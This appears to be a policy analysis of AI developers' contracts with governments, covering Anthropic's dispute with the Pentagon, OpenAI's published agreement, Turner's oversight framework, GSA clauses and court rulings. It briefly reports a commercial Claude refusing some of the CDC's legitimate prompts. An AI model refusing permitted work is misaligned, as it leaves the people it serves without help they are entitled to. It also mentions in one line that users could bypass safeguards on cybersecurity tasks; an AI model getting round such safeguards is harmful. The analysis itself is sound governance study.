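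The two courts applied different laws, and their views of the technology are partly compatible. A developer may be unable to change the copy a client is running but still able to change the next one. That gives it some leverage over a client that wants updates, provided the developer is open about the limits it builds in. If it openly sells a model without surveillance abilities, the client can decline it. A developer that secretly made its model fail at surveillance would be doing what the Pentagon feared, and no client could safely trust its software again.

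Limits that a developer trains into a model work even where the company can't monitor its use, but they can also block legitimate uses. A model may not be able to tell a public health agency's question about a pathogen from a criminal's, or a lawful search for a kidnapper from a search for a journalist's source. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's mission.

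Under the Framework, the form of deployment would depend on how dangerous the use is. For uses that could involve targeting or profiling people, a company would supply a model only from its own cloud or on connected machines at the client's site, where it could suspend the service within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe there was a violation. That would be very slow for a targeting system, though quick for a contract dispute. Clients with disconnected machines would get models for narrow tasks such as translation or maintenance, on licenses that expire after 12 months. The company would try to remove other abilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile. A state with skilled engineers and a strong motive might still restore them, or might download another developer's model weights.

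### The visibility problem

A developer is supposed to prevent a government agency from abusing its model, but may know only that the agency is a paying customer. The agency knows how it uses the model and, if it is committing an abuse, has a strong reason to hide it.

Privacy terms cause part of this problem, as they did for Microsoft in Israel, but they often protect people. A hospital should not put patients' records into a system if the supplier's staff can browse them. More monitoring can also add to the harm, because an employee who checks intercepted phone calls for abuse has to listen to them too.

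Classification can prevent a developer from using the warnings its own software produces. The version of Claude for national security users recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software could not intervene when a score was high. This kind of monitoring protects people only if someone outside the suspected unit receives the results and can act on them.

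Legal disclosure is one partial answer. If a government insists on a right to "all lawful use", the Framework would require it to show the developer the legal memoranda explaining why its intended uses are lawful. The developer could then discover, for example, that an agency thinks it can buy citizens' location records from a data broker without a warrant. But the memoranda would only show what the agency's lawyers allow, and its officers may act differently.

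Employees whom the government has cleared to handle secrets can look at the operations directly. They may recognize a misuse that an official would miss, but they usually cannot describe it to uncleared colleagues or the public. The government also decides who gets a clearance. The Framework would place two or three cleared people on a seven-member review body. The uncleared majority would be less dependent on the security establishment, but would have to judge a secret program on whatever their cleared colleagues could lawfully tell them.

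The company and the government could instead agree on a neutral auditor, who would report whether the client was following the terms without revealing operational details to the company. This would reassure a military that does not want a supplier's engineers watching its missions. But the client can veto any candidate it thinks too strict, and an auditor who samples records twice a year may not discover misuse until months after people have been arrested. If the client controls the logs, the auditor also has to trust that they are complete.

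Use-case approval requires the client to describe each purpose before it starts, which can expose an obviously abusive plan. It is less effective against gradual change, because an agency with permission to summarize reports can begin summarizing reports about its critics without buying anything new. Governments also object to asking a supplier's permission during operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic said it had not sought to dictate how the government conducts its missions. Approving broad categories in advance avoids most emergency calls, but misuse is easier to hide within a broader category.

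A developer could combine several of these methods, for instance by having an auditor compare approved uses with automatic logs that the client cannot edit. On a disconnected network, the government would have to agree even to that arrangement and could end it.

### When leverage is strongest

Shift advises companies to look for "moments of traction", including contract negotiations, renewals and maintenance. An AI developer's best moment is usually before it signs a contract, when the agency wants the model but does not yet have it. The developer can still choose the route by which it supplies the model, ask for audit rights, or decline the contract without interrupting a public service.

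A company that gives up this chance may also increase its responsibility. Shift's *Business relationships with limited influence to address risk to people* warns that accepting a role with little control, despite foreseeable harm, may suggest that the company contributed to the harm by omission. A developer that ships weights to a security service with a record of torturing detainees should therefore not expect its inability to see what the service is doing to excuse it later.

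Once a client has built its work around a model, replacing it takes a lot of time and work. The Pentagon used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. ASIS International reported that removing it would probably take at least three months, because operators would have to reconfigure their data inputs and check that the replacements worked as expected. In March 2026, the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and the removal was still unfinished in September.

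In theory, these switching costs give the developer leverage, but a responsible company can seldom use all of it. Cutting off a military during operations could get people killed, including people not accused of any abuse. Anthropic promised to supply its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government permitted. This made its departure safer, but Anthropic also gave up most of the leverage that the Pentagon's dependence might have provided.

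Dependence on one developer also encourages a client to look for a second supplier. The Pentagon's internal portal, for example, makes it easier for staff to switch models for everyday tasks. Specialized systems are harder to move to another model, but a developer will probably lose leverage if several rivals offer similar models and accept the government's terms.

A new model can restore some of a developer's influence. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk, the Trump administration was moving to deploy the company's new Mythos model across the federal government, Axios reported. Agencies wanted to know how to protect their systems from cyberattacks that used it. In August, the California court noted that the government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos. The Pentagon still defended its exclusion of Anthropic, so a government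 can keep talking to a developer whose model it wants without accepting the developer's terms.

### What the state can use against the supplier

The most ordinary leverage a government has over a developer is money. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company expected several hundred million dollars in annual revenue from the public sector in 2026. A developer with many private customers can survive the loss of such a contract more easily than a start-up whose only large customer is the defense ministry. But officials can also frighten private customers away. After the government announced its measures against Anthropic, more than 100 business customers contacted the company to express fear or doubt about being associated with it.

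Regulation gives a state further power over a developer. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arose from concern that users could bypass the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The order did not formally concern the Pentagon's terms and is not proof of retaliation. But after a regulator takes a supplier's newest products off the market, the supplier will be more cautious about quarrelling with another part of the same government.

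Procurement bans can extend beyond the agency in the dispute. A supply chain risk designation, for example, can bar a company from being a subcontractor as well as a direct supplier. An integrator may then drop the developer's model to protect its own government business, even if it thinks the developer is right.

Finally, a government may try to force a developer to supply its model. Hegseth warned Anthropic that the government might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, and also threatened to exclude the company as a security risk. Anthropic called the threats contradictory because they implied both that Claude was essential and that its maker was a danger. The government chose exclusion, so no court had to decide whether it could have forced the company to supply Claude.

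Courts give developers some protection. The California court held in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor. The Washington court then upheld a designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. A developer would have much less protection from a government that controls its country's courts, especially if the developer had offices and employees there.

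### Two developers with the same policy

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, supply AI models to the border agencies of two neighboring countries. Both developers' usage policies forbid customers to sort people by religion. In each country, a newspaper reports that officers are using the model to find asylum seekers of one faith and mark their applications for rejection.

Developer A runs the model in its own cloud, and its contract lets it examine requests after a credible report of abuse. Within two days of such a report, it finds thousands of prompts asking the model to infer an applicant's religion. It blocks those requests but leaves the agency's interpreting service on. It offers to restore the rest of the agency's access if the agency reopens the rejected cases and accepts an outside audit. The agency has a reason to negotiate, because switching to another supplier would take about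 three months. If the agency switches anyway, A will have ended its own part in the abuse and perhaps delayed the agency, but the rejections will continue.

Developer B delivered its weights 18 months ago to a data center with no outside connection. The agency denies the story, and B cannot check. B withdraws its engineers and refuses to send the next version, but the old model keeps sorting applications as well as before. The license ends in six months, though B would have to enforce the expiration in the country's own courts. If the agency wants the newer model badly enough, B can demand an audit before delivering it. Otherwise, B has little left except public criticism and whatever help it can get from other companies and governments.

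B had a better chance to prevent the abuse before delivery, when it could have insisted on connected machines or supplied a model that only translated. The agency might have refused and bought from another developer. But if the agency's hostility toward that faith was already well known, B chose to give up control when it had reason to expect this abuse, and it may have contributed to the harm.

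## Which contract conditions can prevent abuse?

An effective contract condition defines a prohibited use, gives the developer a way to learn of a breach, names who decides whether a breach has occurred, sets a consequence, and bars the client from passing the model to other agencies. If any of these parts is missing, the client can often avoid the condition and continue the abuse.

Suppose a national police force licenses a model to search the phones of suspected drug traffickers. The developer worries that officers will also use it to find out who has been talking to journalists.

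If a contract with the police bars only "violations of privacy", the police can reply that every phone search intrudes on privacy and that theirs are justified. A more useful clause would forbid them to use the model to identify a journalist's source unless a judge has approved the search for that purpose.

If a government uses a model in a way the contract prohibits, and the contract provides no logs, auditor or duty to report, the developer will probably learn of the breach from a newspaper, or never. The developer also needs permission to act on what it learns, since a confidentiality term could stop it from showing the logs to an outside lawyer.

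The police may answer that the journalist was herself a suspect. If the contract doesn't say who settles the question, each side will act on its own reading, and the developer will hesitate to suspend the service because it may owe damages if it is wrong. The parties could give the decision to an arbitrator, but they also need a rule for the time before the ruling, because a decision after eight months won't protect a source whom the police identified in the first week. Under such a rule, the developer could, for instance, block searches of journalists' phones during the dispute but continue to support the trafficking work.

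If termination is the only consequence, the developer has to choose between ending the trafficking investigations and doing nothing. It needs smaller steps too, such as blocking one kind of search, suspending one unit or requiring the police to delete the results. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argues that by the time a supplier to the US military terminates a contract, the conduct it objects to has already happened.

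Finally, the police may give the intelligence service a login. The intelligence service has not signed the contract, so the developer may have no claim against it. The contract should name the agencies that may use the model and require any integrator to put the same limits into its own contracts.

### Red lines in a usage policy

Anthropic's two red lines for the Pentagon, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, did not depend on current law. If Congress had authorized mass surveillance, the company's usage policy would still have forbidden it. However, the word "mass" is ambiguous, and people could disagree about whether it covers a search through 5,000 people's messages.

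The policy was much weaker on detecting breaches, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on classified systems. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A company in that position also cannot tell whether the military has crossed the company's red line on autonomous weapons.

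The Pentagon objected to the part of the arrangement that let the supplier decide whether a breach had occurred. A commander who relies on a model has good reason to worry that the supplier might decide, in the middle of an operation, that the operation breaks the supplier's rules.

Developers can loosen their own red lines. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to supply AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. A red line in a signed contract is somewhat safer because the developer cannot remove it unilaterally, as it can with a published policy, but the two parties can still agree to remove it.

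### What "any lawful use" leaves open

An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. A January 2026 Pentagon directive made this term standard in the department's AI contracts, and Anthropic's refusal to accept it led to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The case for the term is reasonable. Legislatures and courts make the law, which binds officials whatever software they use and is the same for every supplier. An officer who uses four companies' models does not have to learn four usage policies. The government also avoids the risk that a supplier will refuse a lawful order for reasons of its own.

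The term, though, has only the first of the five parts of a safeguard against abuse, and even that part lies outside the contract. The developer gets no logs and no right to suspend use. Tillipman observes that the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so when the model is used. A court may disagree later, but only if someone affected discovers the program and can sue.

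The limit can also change after the contract is signed. A legislature can amend a statute, a president or minister can rewrite an order or a department's policy without a vote, and government lawyers can reinterpret existing text. Suppose an agency needs a warrant to get people's location records from a phone company. Its lawyers later conclude that it may buy the same records from a data broker without one, and the agency feeds the records of two million people into the model. Neither the contract nor the statute has changed, but the developer now supplies a surveillance program it thought it had ruled out.

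A contract can tie its limits to the law as it stood on the day of signing, so that later changes to statutes or policies don't alter them. But the parties can still disagree about what the old text meant, so an explicit ban on analyzing purchased location records would be safer.

A contract term that permits any lawful use allows different things in different countries. In a country that outlaws homosexuality, it would let the police use the model to look for gay people.

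### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on terms that allow lawful use within stated limits. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three red lines: the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

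The contract passages that OpenAI published with the list are narrower. They allow the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". On a plain reading, this limit would not apply to a case where the department stopped requiring human control. The limit on high-stakes decisions covers only those that require a human's approval under the same authorities. On surveillance, the passages ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint.

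After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added terms to their agreement, which OpenAI published on March 2. Under the new terms, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban includes deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, so it addresses the data-broker problem. OpenAI also reported that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. This requirement is a bar on transfer, but it does not appear in the published clauses.

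Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the amended text. Its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", may leave the government to decide what the ban means. The word "intentionally" may also exclude from the ban any surveillance that is a by-product of other work. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign official's contacts and the answer profiles 40 Americans, the department could argue that it did not intend to monitor them. Defining surveillance to include such foreseeable results would extend the ban to these cases.

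The amendment protects Americans, but foreigners abroad get only the original requirement that intelligence work follow US law and have a defined foreign intelligence purpose. Anthropic's red line on surveillance had the same limit. Under the UN Guiding Principles, by contrast, the severity of a harm does not depend on the victim's nationality.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published passages cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but contain no general clause that fixes the law as of signing. Tillipman concludes that outsiders cannot judge how the contract treats later changes in the law without seeing the full agreement.

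#### Technical control, staff and termination

OpenAI's technical control is more promising than its contract's wording. The company supplies the model only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack", the software around a model that can refuse or flag requests. It says it can independently verify compliance and update its classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of use. This safeguard can stop a request before anyone is harmed, while a lawsuit comes afterward. OpenAI argues that this makes its red lines more enforceable than Anthropic's, and Anthropic's lack of access to classified systems supports this.

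OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not allow. Cloud-only supply keeps the model off a drone's own computer, but a model in a data center could still draw up a list of targets for other machines or for a hurried officer. The company therefore also depends on its classifiers and on the agreement's wording about human control.

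The published text does not specify what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Tillipman asks which provision would then control, and reads the January directive as opposing technical refusals as well as contractual ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the safeguard lasts as long as OpenAI's models are better than those of a rival with fewer objections.

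OpenAI's cleared staff are also expected to both support the military and watch for misuse, and these jobs can conflict. An amended contract document that Biddle obtained provides for company engineers to help the military use the system, including in "warfighting support settings". OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will also be "in the loop". The researchers might well notice a misuse, but an engineer whose job is to make the system work for a military command is not an independent inspector. If the command were committing abuses, that engineer's help could also make OpenAI a contributor to them.

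OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. This may be harder in practice. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until the administration had a replacement.

Much of the agreement remains secret. In the amended document, dated February 27, the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain who decides whether a breach has occurred and what OpenAI may do during a dispute. Biddle found no such section in the released documents on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks, which might contain one.

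The status of the released papers is disputed. Biddle says a government lawyer confirmed that the document with the "minimal refusal rates" wording was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

The table compares the three approaches on the five parts of a condition.

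| Part | Anthropic's usage policy | "Any lawful use" alone | OpenAI's agreement, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Two red lines, whatever the law permits | Whatever the law forbids | Stated limits, mostly tied to law and Pentagon policy |
| Learning of a breach | Almost nothing on classified systems | No provision | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff |
| Who decides | Anthropic, which the Pentagon disputed | The government, then perhaps a court | Unpublished |
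| Consequence | Refusal or termination | Whatever the rest of the contract provides | Termination; perhaps blocked requests |
| Passing it on | Depends on the contract with each user or integrator | No added limit | New agreement needed for military intelligence agencies |

### Turner's proposed framework

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) expecting that Google's lawyers would not tighten the draft and that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all". The framework covers all five parts in detail and applies to any body with coercive power, from an army to a town's police.

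Its first standard, on force, bars a company's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person independently judges each attack. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate fails this test, even if an officer approves every one. The standard also covers non-lethal force, but it exempts automatic defenses against incoming missiles.

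The second standard bars a government from using the AI to pick suspects out of bulk data. The agency must already have facts about the particular person, and being on a list of people of one nationality is not enough. The definition of bulk data includes purchased records and applies once the data enters the system, so an agency could not escape the limit by reinterpreting the word "collection".

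The Framework makes these standards enforceable by dividing deployments into three tiers and barring targeting and the analysis of individuals on disconnected machines. If a client obstructs monitoring or audits, the company suspends the client's use of its AI within 15 days unless the company regains sufficient access. Agencies must notify the company before they share the AI with another agency. Notice gives the company less control than a right to refuse would, although a transfer to another police or security body also triggers a review. Integrators must pass the standards on to their customers.

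Seven senior staff would review the contracts. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government clients and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer. They would have ten business days to review a sensitive contract and could extend that by ten more. They could not veto it, but a finding of non-compliance would put it on hold until the chief scientist or chief executive either started to correct the problem or explained in writing why the company would proceed. The reviewers would have the final word only on monitoring, which the company could not remove or weaken without their approval.

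Each year, the company would tell its AI staff how often leaders had overruled the reviewers, at what level, and whether the reviewers still disagreed. Employees assigned to a deployment could also ask about its status. If leaders had overruled a finding on that deployment, the company could not force those employees to keep working on it.

The review of contracts already in force would take up to 180 days. The company would then have 30 days to correct a breach involving targeting, 90 days for one involving untargeted profiling of people in the United States, and 365 days for any other breach.

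#### Objections to the framework

Critics can fairly object that reporting only the number of overruled findings is a weak sanction. Staff might learn that leaders had overruled three findings, but not which contracts were involved or how serious the breaches were. The public and the people under surveillance would learn nothing. Turner counters that leaders could not quietly disband the group, because they would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. A company is also more likely to adopt an advisory body than one that can cancel its contracts. But reporting the number would change little in a company whose employees were afraid to object.

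The weak protection of foreigners is a more serious problem. In the United States, the AI could analyze an individual only with a judge's approval. In an active conflict abroad, an authorized military operation could use it to identify people the military didn't already know about, and that exception might cover much of the analysis of intercepted calls in Gaza. The deadlines also disadvantage foreigners. Untargeted profiling of people abroad falls into the 365-day group, so a program could run for about 18 months after the company adopted the Framework. That is very hard to reconcile with the UN principle that more severe abuse calls for faster change.

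The company must be able to suspend a service within 72 hours, but the chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to do so. Turner concedes that they may face contractual, operational and political resistance during active military operations. A targeting breach would do the most damage during such operations.

The legal argument for the Framework has also weakened. Turner warned companies that they could face liability like CACI's after the March 2026 appeals court ruling on torture at Abu Ghraib, but the court vacated that ruling in August. The Framework would also have a company lawyer attend the reviewers' meetings to keep their records confidential, but US courts generally do not protect business discussions just because a lawyer was in the room. If the arrangement worked, it would keep evidence from victims, even though the Guiding Principles call for formal reporting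 where there is a risk of severe harm.

Finally, a government may refuse such conditions. The company would decline contracts whose secrecy rules prevented monitoring, which would rule out some intelligence work. Turner acknowledges that no major cloud provider has adopted anything comparable.

### Terms that weaken exit

A government can also write conditions that restrict its supplier, as Israel reportedly did in Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Google and Amazon. In 2021, *The Times of Israel* quoted a Finance Ministry lawyer, Zviel Ganz, as saying that the tender terms barred the companies from shutting down services under boycott pressure or denying them to particular government bodies. *The Guardian* reported in October 2025 that the companies could not suspend Israel's access even if Israel violated their terms of service. Google has said that Israeli ministries using its commercial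 cloud must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The companies and the government have not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against it.

Israel had an understandable reason to want such terms. A state that moves tax and health records to foreign companies' servers needs to know that a pressure campaign abroad will not cut off its access. But the reported terms ban companies from singling out government bodies. If one army unit used the cloud for abuse, a company would normally want to cut off that unit and keep serving hospitals. That would breach the contract, and so would withdrawing altogether. A fairer continuity term would guarantee essential public services and let the company suspend a government body on credible evidence of grave abuse.

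In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for civilian departments, proposed similar terms for its AI contracts. The draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The AI system would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have had to retrain the model. The clause would have overridden any usage policy that conflicted with it.

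Under the draft, a developer would have lost its ability to prohibit uses, its right to refuse and probably its power to suspend. Breaches would also have been harder to detect, because the draft let people review government data only as needed to run the service or respond to incidents. The draft did little to prevent the model from passing from one agency to another, because it defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA.

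Parts of the draft addressed real problems. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, supports the government's efforts to test AI systems, control its data and avoid dependence on one supplier, but points out that the ban on refusals could make the draft's separate demand for truthful answers harder to meet. Suppliers often make a model decline medical or legal questions because its answers are unreliable.

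GSA published a much narrower version on June 17. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), it dropped both the lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals. The government could use a model only for the work described in the contract or order, so a developer could again define the permitted purpose narrowly. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that contractors would not have to disclose model weights. This matters because a government with the weights could keep running the model after the developer withdrew.

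The June text still posed some obstacles. It kept strict limits on human access to government data and dropped the earlier provision that let the parties adjust key terms for an individual order. It also tightened the rules on "unbiased AI", which Jenner & Block considers a practical concern for suppliers whose models have built-in safety policies.

*The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the draft clause treated system records as protected government data if they contained "government usage context", a term it left undefined. A contractor could use protected data only to perform or support the contract, or with an official's written permission. A developer might therefore have needed the government's permission to investigate a pattern of refused requests for signs of abuse, if the pattern revealed what an agency was doing.

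After its June draft, GSA issued a clause ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reported on October 1 in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause included some changes that industry groups had requested and had an effective date of October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The March and June drafts show what GSA considered, but a developer negotiating now should work from the October text.

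### Why the type of contract matters

The same condition can have different effects under different kinds of US government contract. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. When the government buys commercial software, it usually starts from the license the seller offers the public, though it can insist on broader rights. A developer's usage policy can therefore become part of the contract's ordinary terms.

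The rulebook is less helpful to the developer once a dispute begins. The government can end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work. The contractor must normally keep performing while it pursues a claim, and if it wins, it usually receives money. A developer that found an agency using its model to track journalists might have to keep providing the service for months while it disputed that use.

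An "other transaction" agreement is a more flexible contract outside those rules. The Pentagon uses these agreements for prototypes, among other things. The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reports that the four companies' 2025 deals were of this type. OpenAI did not identify the legal form of its February 2026 agreement, but it is probably also an other transaction, because the documents Biddle obtained are amendments to the 2025 deals.

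The ordinary statute on contract disputes does not apply to these agreements. The two sides negotiate their own rules on disputes, termination and remedies, or go without. A developer that the government badly needs can therefore ask for a right to block a disputed use immediately, followed by a quick decision from an arbitrator with a security clearance. A developer that signs in a hurry may have neither the standard protections nor any it negotiated itself.

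When an agency gets a model through an integrator, a second contract is involved. Claude, for example, reached classified networks partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The developer's rights may then come from its commercial agreement with the integrator, and the agency's from a government contract that the developer did not sign. If the first contract forbids tracking journalists and the second allows any lawful use, the integrator may be unable to honor both. The developer should require the integrator to get the agency's written acceptance of the limits, including the developer's right to suspend access, before the agency receives the model.

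## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a new contract term from the Pentagon but was willing to keep supplying Claude on the old terms. The government then excluded Anthropic from military work and told every federal agency to stop using its models. The case is therefore better evidence of what a government can do to a reluctant supplier than of what happens when a developer leaves by choice.

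### From the contract to the ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025, and in August Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

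The dispute began in the fall of 2025 over a deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its usage restrictions but kept the two red lines, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and Under Secretary Michael traded emails and draft wording from December 4 until March 4.

Hegseth's "any lawful use" directive of January 9, 2026, left little room for compromise. He put the instruction under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth also said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

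Then a military operation made the Pentagon more suspicious. On January 3, US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in February Axios reported that they had used Claude in the operation. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt the software would keep working. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

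The California court could not tell from the government's records whether the executive had asked if the use was legal, if it was moral, or if Claude could do the task. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and he wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted it. Amodei also told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection. Still, a commander could reasonably be uneasy about a supplier that asks questions about a mission, even if the supplier does nothing to stop it.

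On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, but that the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it requested.

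At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that a company selling boots to the army could no longer use Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this ban.

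### What each side was defending

Anthropic had a different reason for each red line. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would leave Americans exposed. It also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Only new law would resolve the surveillance objection. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could kill people, though a better model might one day resolve that concern.

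The Pentagon said it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department on this, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued more calmly that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

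The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war if the company thought someone had crossed a red line. Michael gave this warning in a March 2 memorandum, where he also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

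The two sides disagreed over uses that Anthropic considered dangerous but that the law allows, or may allow, so they could disagree even if neither wanted anything illegal. Neither could give way on these uses without giving up the point it was defending.

### The designations and the removal of Claude

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company received the notices on March 4, and that same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memorandum. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the email was hard to reconcile with the memorandum. She found it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

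Anthropic was not always conciliatory. In an internal message of February 27, which the news site *The Information* published in early March, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's rival deal "safety theater". He also told employees that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The contract talks produced no agreement.

Civilian agencies acted within days of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury ended its use of Anthropic's products, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. None of these agencies had been involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

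The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, in an order that the California court dates to March 5 and Bot Mutiny dates to March 6. That limit expired at the start of September, and the Pentagon missed it. It eventually said that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven Smart System, and the BBC reported the end of use on October 5. Hegseth had wanted to exclude Anthropic "effective immediately", but replacing it took about seven months.

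### Why two courts disagreed

Because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. It challenged the designation under Section 3252, part of a 2011 defense act, before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to seek review in that court.

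| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
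| First ruling | March 26: all the measures halted | April 8: exclusion stays in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |

#### Lin's rulings

Lin's March injunction halted the government's measures, but the Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic and move to other suppliers by lawful means. In August, Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

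Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The limits on Claude had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and nobody in the government's records raised a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The government replied that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, but she found that it had not shown this.

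Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk. She read Section 3252 as a defense against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a system, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon had also skipped several safeguards. Its records contained no discussion of milder measures. Under its own rules, the under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did so instead.

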